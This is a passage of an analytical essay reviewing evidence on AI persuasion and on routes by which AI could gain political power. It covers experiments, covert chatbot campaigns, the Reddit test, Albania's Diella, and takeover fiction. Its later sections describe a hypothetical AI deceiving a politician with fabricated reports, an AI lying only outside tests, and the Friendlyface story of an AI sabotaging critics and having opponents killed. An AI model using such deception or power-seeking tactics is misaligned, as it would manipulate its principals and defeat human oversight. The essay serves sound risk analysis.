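The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent another eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more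 factual claims, but their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

No individual human was as persuasive as the AI. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9. Weak human persuaders probably don't explain the result, though the researchers did not test experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople. They also disabled copying and pasting, which kept AI-written text out of the human conversations but may have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers.

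### The advantage of saying more

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the AI had to roughly match the debaters' message length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7.

The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That figure comes from only 13 group averages, so it does not prove that making more claims caused the greater persuasion, but participants' ratings fit that explanation. They rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower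 on how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them. If warmth had been the main source of the AI's advantage, the ratings for enjoyment and understanding should have dropped more.

*Just the Facts* (2026) supports the same explanation with a more direct test. Its experiment had an AI try to argue people out of conspiracy theories and changed one feature of the conversation at a time. An AI that was not told to persuade and only supplied facts and counterarguments still lowered belief by 11.6 points. Belief fell by 11.9 points when the exchange was presented as a debate, and by 9.1 when people were warned that the AI would try to persuade them. None of these versions was detectably weaker than the original. Every version except the one without facts had at least a 97% probability of retaining half or more of the original effect.

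*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), a larger study by an overlapping team, had already found signs of this. The researchers had 19 language models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They gave the models one of eight strategies, including telling stories and appealing to a person's moral values. Offering a lot of facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

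A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points more than a 200-word message written by the model, which moved them 6.9 points. Training also made models more persuasive. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least a dozen possible replies would persuade best, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. Limiting access to the biggest models would therefore not keep persuasive AI out of people's hands.

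Model size and personal information added less. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that telling the model about the person it was talking to, such as their age, party and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points. They estimated an effect of 15.9 points with every favourable condition combined, or 26.5 among people who had started out opposed. Those are large effects for one chat, but they are not evidence of a sudden jump to an AI that nobody can resist.

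In these experiments, AI's advantage came mainly from having more to say, and reading the person hardly helped. The campaign adviser in the invented story, by contrast, succeeds because it reads each person well. The advantage found in the experiments could shrink in a meeting, where people speak at similar speeds and a minister would not listen to 37 factual claims. It would be more useful to an AI that wrote the minister's briefing papers.

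### Voters and candidates

Many people have firmer opinions about who should be president than about most policy questions. Another team, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, tested whether AI could change those opinions too, in a study published in *Nature* the same week as the one in *Science*. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The AI had instructions to be respectful, keep to the facts and fit its arguments to the person's stated preferences.

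Support for the AI's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The shift was larger among people who initially opposed the candidate, and when the conversation was about policies rather than personality. About a third of the shift remained a month later. The team ran similar experiments before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary reposted by e-mc2.gr, reports that more than 5,800 people took part across the three countries. Science News reported in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the conversations in all three countries moved voters towards the candidate they had liked less.

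Another 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The shift there reached double digits, perhaps because few people had made up their minds. The contrast suggests that an AI would find it easier to decide votes on obscure questions than to change the loyalties that guide how people vote.

A shift of 2 or 3 points in support does not mean a shift of 2 or 3% of the vote, since someone who moves from 10 to 13 still votes for the other side. But Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising typically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, so even small effects from a chatbot could matter in a close race. The participants had agreed to take part and, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, knew the AI would try to persuade them. A campaign would first have to get voters to start the conversation.

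### Promoting false beliefs

If people respond to the number of claims, an AI might be just as persuasive with false ones. In the *Science* study, the most persuasive settings tended to be the least accurate. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the errors may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told another model to invent information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

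People were not good at noticing the errors. In the comparison with debaters, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no relation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and the participant's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories in the first three experiments were rated false in fact-checking.

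The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief rose 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell 12.1 when it argued against, a difference small enough to be chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o complied just as readily and produced similar effects, 11.9 points up and 12.9 down. The true side had an advantage in producing large shifts in the first experiment, where 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one.

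In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief in a theory by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6. One reason was that in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it made little attempt to do so, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. Even when it did try, its effect was only 64% of the ordinary model's. Some effect remained because the AI could still pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context, so a fact-checker would find little to correct in any single sentence.

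The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote them and usually argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to mislead. A capable model can therefore be hard to use for this kind of deception, although three of the four developers had not built theirs that way. Such refusals protect people against a human who wants to misuse a model, but they are less reassuring about an AI with aims of its own, which might behave honestly in tests and lie when that served its aims.

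Correction worked well after the first experiment. The researchers told participants that the AI had probably misled them, and a second AI went through the false claims one by one. Participants' belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the conditions were unusually good. The researchers disclosed the deception themselves, and the correction came within minutes from an AI that had read the whole conversation. In politics, a correction might come weeks later from somebody the listener dislikes.

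### From opinions to power

An AI trying to gain power would need people to do things for it, some of which would require sacrifices. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but nobody could lose more than £1. When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect from either the canvassers or the AI.

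Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions. The models talked with 14,779 British adults about petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, which people signed with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Signing is a real action, but it takes only a minute and leads to some unwanted email, so the results only partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that participants in persuasion tests give up little or nothing.

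In the petition experiments, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Offering facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the techniques raised it by 23.7 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI looking for helpers might therefore do better to find people who already partly agree with it than to try to convert its opponents.

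Nearly all of these conversations were between strangers, whereas the prime minister in the story has relied on her adviser for years. Evidence suggests that familiarity could make an AI either more or less persuasive. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, the AI became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the humans did not. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Someone who talks to an AI every day would hear its arguments again before they faded, but it is unclear whether the effects would add up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people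 about a tenth as far as one open conversation.

Loyalty is harder to measure than opinion. A loyal person stands by someone even when doing so is against their own interests, and none of these experiments asked participants to take the AI's side in a dispute. The nearest measure is trust in AI, which rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, after a conversation in which the AI had misled participants. People who trusted AI more were also easier to persuade, which suggests that trust and persuasion could each increase the other. However, people who used AI often were harder to persuade, so experience may make people somewhat more cautious.

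The participants were also ordinary members of the public, mostly paid by the hour, not ministers or generals. Officials often know their subject well, and knowledge gave some protection. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues estimated that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. That difference is modest, and it doesn't show how AI would fare with someone who has a career to protect and a staff whose job is to find flaws in an argument. But ministers also have to decide many questions outside their own field, where they may know no more than the participants did.

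An AI in politics would also have opponents. In most of these experiments, nobody argued against the AI or warned participants about its motives. Such warnings could make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions if they thought it was politically biased. Opponents could also use AI, and might have an advantage in public if they were telling the truth. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about the conspiracy theory before and after the conversation. The share who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against the theory. When the AI argued for it, the share rose by at most 9 points, which could be due to chance, even with models that had raised private belief by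 20 points or more.

This reluctance to speak up would hamper an AI that needed open support from a crowd. It would be less of an obstacle to the AI in the story, which only needs the general to privately doubt that the union will strike.

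## How far AI persuasion works outside experiments

Outside experiments, nobody pays people to discuss politics with a chatbot, so an AI trying to change their minds must first get them onto the subject and may have to hide its purpose. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a November 2026 study by the political scientists Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, measured how much difference these obstacles make.

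### A chatbot with a hidden purpose

The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one, such as web search and voice, and emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 people enrolled, and 3,160 of them were active enough to enter the main experiment. Everyone first used the assistant for four weeks to get used to it. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups and published their analysis plan before collecting any results.

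For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the assistant that was secretly instructed to argue against their opinion of universal basic income, an unconditional regular payment to everyone. When a conversation touched on jobs, money or automation, the assistant was told to add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation and only if it fitted naturally. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these groups, of 632 people, had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

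Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The researchers estimated that in a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points among the people who had it. The covert campaign would have shifted it by 1 point, which could be due to chance.

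### Why the open conversation did ten times as much

Most people hardly ever heard the covert argument. After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then gave every group an economic news story and a list of suggested topics on the home screen, which created more openings. Even so, 40% of the covert group never came across the subject, and the assistant raised it in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

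The rarity of the argument explains only part of the gap, though. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or roughly 0.07 standard deviations. That is about twice the average effect across everyone, but still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

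Length probably explains part of the remaining difference. The sentences about basic income had a median total of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information. The effect may also have faded. It was about 0.10 among people whose conversations gave the assistant an opening to raise basic income in the day before the final survey, and 0.06 among those whose conversations did so in the week before, but these people were not a random sample. Repetition did not visibly increase the effect. The researchers used earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings. The top third heard its argument more than twice as often as the bottom third but did not change their minds any more.

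Hiding the intent to persuade can make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted certain products to shoppers. When those products carried a "Sponsored" label and shoppers knew in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, 55.5% chose a promoted product. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intention, 40.7% did.

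The political chatbot's purpose was not completely hidden, either. Its users rated it as slightly more biased than the ordinary version and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the other groups trusted theirs, and they sent about as many messages. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but would also be easier to catch, since anyone can ask a chatbot the same question every month and compare the answers.

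The chatbot had some advantages, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid people for every week in which they held at least ten conversations. But Velez and colleagues tested a mild form of persuasion. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, without training a model to persuade or feeding it biased sources. They cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the first effect was so small. They also tested only one issue, with ordinary voters who knew that they might see persuasive material. Nobody in the covert group had asked the assistant what to think about basic income, whereas an adviser usually gives an opinion because someone asked for it.

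### AI in the 2026 midterms

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for effects in real-world politics and finds almost none. The most expensive attempt was in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns had spent $137 million on AI-made advertisements by mid-October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), and Tadepalli, citing a later Wesleyan release, gives a total of at least $187 million. Campaigns had spent virtually nothing on such ads in the previous election cycle, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, and more than 70% of the AI videos were not labeled as AI-made.

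Republican-affiliated sponsors accounted for 88% of the spending on the 220 ads in Wesleyan's October count, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026). The Republicans then lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the ads had worked, they should have produced a late swing towards the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

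This is weak evidence about AI persuasion. A video ad made with AI cannot answer a viewer's objections, and in experiments AI did best when it could hold a conversation. The polls are not much help either, because an ad that changed minds in September would already have affected the October polls, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads. The results do rule out an effect large enough to overwhelm everything else in the election.

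Text messages come closer to what the experiments tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns loaded chatbots with approved material and had them text voters, sometimes to persuade them and sometimes just to learn what they cared about. One system can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia, used such a chatbot despite being "personally pretty against AI". According to Tadepalli, one campaign told CBS that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and only 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

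Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 17,000 of them reply. Even if the chatbot persuaded one in five of them to switch sides, far more than experiments on real candidates suggest, that would be 3,400 votes. The margin would change by less than 0.7 percentage points, too little to detect when the polls are off by four. The midterms are therefore good evidence that AI struggled to get voters to talk to it, but weak evidence of how well it persuaded those who did.

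### Getting people to listen

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, expected this. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli similarly describes the experiments as "easy-mode persuasion", because participants volunteer their attention and trust the AI by default.

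*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Simon reports its estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. The saving is modest because AI makes only the conversation nearly free, and the estimate also includes the cost of finding voters and getting them to reply.

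Few people start political conversations with AI themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, says that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

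The settled views that Simon mentions may be less of an obstacle to an AI that does not need to win elections by itself, because it could focus on questions where few people have made up their minds, like the Massachusetts ballot measure.

### Influence operations and unseen effects

Governments have also tried to use AI to spread propaganda from accounts that hide who runs them. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on these covert influence operations, published in May 2024. None of the five operations in it scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures reach from 1 (posts that stay within one community) to 6 (a campaign that provokes a policy response or a call to violence). Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

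These failures involved models about two years older than the ones that beat elite debaters. OpenAI can also report only the operations it detects, and a careful operator could avoid its monitoring by running an open model on their own computers. So the report is decent evidence that early AI text was not enough to find an audience, but poor evidence about what a skilled operator could do in late 2026.

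Tadepalli also doubts that hundreds of fake accounts arguing for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China changed any minds, and asks whether readers have ever seen effective AI persuasion online. Readers might have seen it without knowing, since anyone a fake account persuaded would remember reading a good argument from a stranger. The lack of a visible effect proves less when the effect would be hard to notice. An election landslide caused by chatbots would be hard to overlook, but a few hundred changed minds in a specialist debate would leave almost no trace.

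### The covert test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich showed that AI persuasion can easily go unnoticed. For several months in 2024 and 2025, they posted more than a thousand AI-written comments under invented identities on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and give a mark called a delta to any comment that changes their mind. For some of the comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's users did not know about the test until the researchers told the moderators.

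In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) reports that the AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. In an earlier, related OpenAI test, where contractors rated written arguments, GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile. Linch considers the percentile less important than how readily the AI lied. It posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

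The test was a serious ethical failure because nobody had agreed to take part, and people who had come to the forum to argue in good faith confided in fictional victims and counsellors. The researchers abandoned the study after the backlash. Linch thinks the dishonesty made the test more realistic, since an AI attempting a takeover would presumably lie too. Most experiments may understate what AI can do because ethics rules forbid this kind of deception.

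The study shows that an AI can persuade people outside a laboratory when they have asked for an argument and don't know it comes from an AI. That falls far short of mass persuasion. People on this forum ask strangers to change their minds, so the AI did not have to win their attention, and they lose nothing by awarding a delta. The study also compared the AI with whoever happened to comment, not with trained persuaders.

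Velez and colleagues found something similar in a pilot before their main experiment. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had secret instructions to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health. The other half got a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the later covert campaign on basic income. About 0.10 remained after three weeks, and after nine weeks the researchers could no longer detect an effect. The pilot and the campaign used the same familiar assistant, and it hid its purpose in both. One clear difference is that people in the pilot had come to talk about the subject.

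### Weighing the field against the laboratory

In the October 2026 article, Linch tries to combine all of this into one estimate. The article uses "persuasion" to cover not only winning arguments but also lying, building relationships, capturing attention, shaping what people want and changing what they think everyone else believes. Linch's best guess is that current AI is somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in this sense, where the professionals are, for example, salespeople, marketers and diplomats doing their own jobs.

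Laboratory results alone would suggest a higher rating. Linch accepts them but calls the set-ups contrived, and argues that if AI were as good as professionals across the board, it should by now have had more visible effects on the world. Linch gives this overall impression of limited effects more weight than the experiments, with moderate uncertainty. In a December 2026 follow-up, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch puts AI between professional and peak human level in the laboratory but keeps the lower estimate for the real world.

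The follow-up's argument, which is based on how much industries use AI, is better than the general impression. As far as Linch can tell, AI use in industries that depend on persuasion is about the same as in other office work and much lower than in software engineering. Companies would have good reason to use AI that sold better than their sales staff, so ordinary levels of use suggest that AI does not yet do the whole job. But companies can be slow to change, and a sales team may keep clients through years of acquaintance that no newcomer, human or AI, could match.

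Linch and the laboratory researchers disagree partly about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes capturing attention, so a chatbot fails if a voter ignores its text message. The experiments would not have included that voter. Linch's definition is the right one for judging whether an AI could build a movement from nothing, but it is less useful for an AI that people already consult, because that AI already has their attention.

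Linch does not find the low estimate reassuring, and expects that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders. But the December article says that superhuman persuasion now seems somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can do all AI research by itself.

### Strangers and trusted advisers

The field evidence is mostly about strangers trying to get people to listen, or an assistant making an unsolicited remark. The prime minister's AI in the invented story has already overcome the obstacles that Simon and Tadepalli describe, because she asks for its opinion every day.

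The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical case of the kind it argues we should worry about. A busy politician's AI wants to turn the politician against a long-serving human adviser, so it fabricates a report that the adviser is secretly undermining the politician. Over the next month, the chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been in the office, and a think tank publishes graphs showing that the adviser's foreign policy advice was bad. Angry emails, amplified by the AI, also arrive from constituents about an issue the adviser had said to ignore. When the politician asks for evidence in the adviser's favor, the AI picks out the weakest.

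The politician also remembers the last time they overruled the AI, on an infrastructure bill. Their state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs, and the AI spent hours helping to limit the damage. Trusting the AI is therefore sensible, and its one lie looks just like all the surprising things it said that turned out to be true. Checking everything would also make the politician slower than rivals who do not. The claim is only that most people would come to believe something slightly crazy, such as that an old colleague had betrayed them, not that an AI could convince anyone of anything.

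An adviser may not need to lie often. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that an AI could be exceptionally good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the other person, and could then make the case for them with true evidence. An adviser who knows a minister's problems in detail is better placed to find such actions than a chatbot texting strangers it knows almost nothing about.

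One commenter on the post is unconvinced, arguing that governments already depend on technical advisers with their own aims, who exaggerate the threats in their field or have political biases. These advisers are influential without being extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived them. The commenter expects much the same from AI unless events become so complicated that leaders cannot follow them, even with competing advisers, and have to defer on nearly everything.

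The post's author replies that human advisers have been tolerable because each reaches only a few decision-makers, who still do most of the important thinking themselves. A single AI could advise a minister, the minister's staff and the minister's rivals, and summarise the documents each of them reads. Checking one source against another would not help much if the same system had written both. This differs from any human adviser's position, but the difference depends on one system, or several that cooperate, doing most of the work across a government. With two independent systems, the minister could at least compare their summaries.

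There is little direct evidence either way. In the basic income experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who already trusted the assistant and 0.021 among those who did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Four weeks of paid tasks are also a poor proxy for years of good advice. The social media pilot comes closer, because people discussed the subject at length with an assistant they knew, but they had nothing at stake and the effect wore off within about two months. A temporary effect can still matter, because a minister who dismisses an adviser on bad advice cannot easily undo the decision later.

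After the author explained that the post was about AIs that outperform people at every kind of remote work, the commenter agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to them. But the commenter would not call this persuasion, because the influence would come from the AI's competence and hardly depend on its skill with words. If that is right, an AI could gain influence over a government by getting better at economics or military planning, even if its scores on persuasion tests stayed the same.

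## Gaining political office, directly or through people

An AI could gain political power by formally holding office, making decisions an office-holder has delegated to it, advising an office-holder, or backing people who rise to office and then do as it wishes. These routes differ in how much power they give and how easily people could take it back.

| Route | What the AI gains | What stands in the way | How people could undo it |
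|---|---|---|---|
| Office in name | A title, plus any real powers that officials attach to it | Constitutions and election laws that reserve office for people | Cancel the appointment |
| Delegated decisions | Control over whatever the office-holder hands over | Duties to decide in person, and rights of appeal | Overrule the AI, or have a court cancel the decision |
| Advice | Influence that grows with trust | Hardly any law, only the custom of consulting several people | Stop asking, or replace the office-holder |
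| Human proxies | A share in the power of everyone it backs | Laws on bribery, campaign money and fraud | Find the proxies and remove each of them |

The boundaries are easy to cross without anyone noticing. A minister who asks an AI about every contract and never rejects its answer has delegated the decisions to it, even if the minister still signs them.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a cabinet title to Diella, a chatbot with the face and voice of an actress in traditional dress. Diella ran on OpenAI's language models and had started that January as a guide to the government's online services. Rama promised it would help make public tenders "100% free of corruption". When he played a video of Diella addressing parliament, the opposition protested so loudly that the session ended after 25 minutes, without the usual debate on the new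 government's programme.

The president's decree had made Rama responsible for creating and running a virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out this provision, and on 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges refused. According to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), the court held that using AI cannot create, transfer or replace public powers. But it found no grounds for reviewing the decrees, because they were not general rules, the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute between branches of the state, and there was no actual office-holder whose eligibility the court could check.

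The court published its full reasons a month later. They describe Diella as a program without legal capacity and a tool for processing procurement data, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Two judges dissented and would have struck down the decrees as unconstitutional.

Under the ruling, Diella has no power of its own, so Rama is answerable for what Diella does. The rules on who may be a minister and what other interests a minister may have therefore do not apply to Diella. If its assessments ever decided who won contracts, it would have much of a minister's influence without the checks that apply to ministers.

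That had not happened by late 2026, as far as the public record shows. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. Speaking at the United Nations in September, Rama called Diella an "instrument" of AI (Zëri, *Rama*, 2026). In November he said that Diella would oversee a new system of centralised purchasing (24 Orë, *Modeli i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara, Rama*, 2026). A second virtual assistant, Gjoni, is due to join Diella (Kokonozi, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, 2026). Eight days after the court published the reasons for its ruling, the public broadcaster still used the title "Minister Diella" in a headline (Kalemi, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026).

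People made all the known decisions in this case. The Swiss journalist Nicole Anliker notes that the agency that built Diella reports directly to Rama. Prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, though they had not indicted anyone by August 2026. According to IntelliNews, the suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development. The charges matter because whoever maintains such a system can change what it does. The case is therefore poor evidence that an AI can win office by its own efforts, though it suggests that a government may give an AI a grand title before explaining what the AI will do.

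### AI on the ballot

In the British general election of July 2024, voters in Brighton Pavilion could choose "AI Steve". The legal candidate was a businessman, Steve Endacott, and the AI was a chatbot that talked with residents about policy. Endacott promised to vote in Parliament as local people directed through the system, so residents would have decided his votes as long as he kept his word. He received 179 votes in the election.

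Victor Miller went further when he ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, that summer. He promised to let VIC, a chatbot built on ChatGPT, make all the decisions while he shook hands and signed papers. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that VIC could not run for office because it was not a qualified voter. Miller could run as himself, and he lost heavily in the August primary. OpenAI shut the chatbot down for breaking the company's rules on political campaigning. Even if Miller had won, he would have been the mayor and could have ignored VIC's decisions.

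Path to Rebirth, a Japanese party with no seats in the national parliament, announced in September 2025 that an AI would lead it. Its founder had left after the party won no seats in the upper house election that July. A doctoral student, Koki Okumura, became the formal leader, with the job of assisting the AI. He said the AI would decide matters such as how to distribute the party's resources but would not tell members what to do politically.

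In all of these cases, a person proposed the AI, chose the software and kept the legal power. The AI was publicly named, so journalists, officials and voters had an obvious target. An AI that wanted power would have good reason to avoid this attention. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, was criticised in 2025 when he said that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion, but no law stopped him and he needed no decree. He made the decisions himself. There is no known case of an AI choosing politicians and backing them for its own ends, and the detailed accounts of how one might gain power are fiction.

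### Friendlyface

One such story, written in 2023 at the AI Safety Camp, a research programme, follows an assistant called Friendlyface. It never seeks public office but becomes powerful because a company, its customers and eventually a government cannot manage without it.

The company, MegaAI, trains Friendlyface with three AI judges, which rate whether each decision is lawful, healthy for the user and something the user will be glad of in hindsight. Testers love Friendlyface, and some feel understood for the first time. The safety team worries that it may be hiding another goal until after its release. Managers, afraid of a competitor, give the team four weeks to prove this and launch the product when the team fails. Friendlyface has needed no political skill so far, because it has been useful and well behaved, and the managers have treated a lack of proof that it is dangerous as permission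 to go ahead.

MegaAI also gets lucky when the rival product turns out to be so full of errors that users make fun of it. The company becomes the most valuable in history. Then people who get in the way start to have problems. Competitors lose data and their best staff. After a magazine publishes evidence against Friendlyface, a report accuses one of the journalists of taking money from a competitor. The head of the safety team loses his job over documents that supposedly show him helping a rival.

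The story never confirms that Friendlyface arranged any of this. A ruthless human fixer could have managed any one of these operations, but managing all of them without being caught would be much harder. Suppose, for illustration, that each operation independently has a 95% chance of staying secret. The chance that twenty operations all stay secret is then 0.95^20, or about 36%. Friendlyface needs either superhuman skill at this stage or much more luck than a single operation would require.

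Meanwhile the company's managers have stopped making decisions. The finance chief admits that each morning she reads the emails Friendlyface has written and just says "send", sometimes without knowing who the recipient is. When she asks the chief executive whom to fire if the choice were between her and the AI, the chief executive answers, "You of course." A year after the launch, the board members are figureheads. Officials worry about MegaAI's power, but they value the weapons and intelligence it provides, and lobbying and lawsuits delay their attempts at oversight. Friendlyface needs little more than ordinary office politics here, because people already depend on it.

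The ending requires much more than social skill. Friendlyface detects opponents before they act, controls their devices and bank accounts, and has some of them killed in staged accidents, while highly automated factories supply its growing number of data centres. By then it relies mainly on surveillance and infrastructure. The story, which is not meant as a prediction, also assumes no effective regulation and no pause in AI development. The boardroom scenes are the most believable part because they require only that the AI give good advice to busy managers.

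### The chief executive behind the president

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Alex Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project, contains more politics. Kastner borrows the timeline and the fictional company, OpenBrain, from the project's *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superintelligence, but in his version the AI works for a human. He assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want but cannot easily check which goals it has, that one company is well ahead of the rest, and that its chief executive is hungry for power. The project's members estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator, if AI does not take over by itself.

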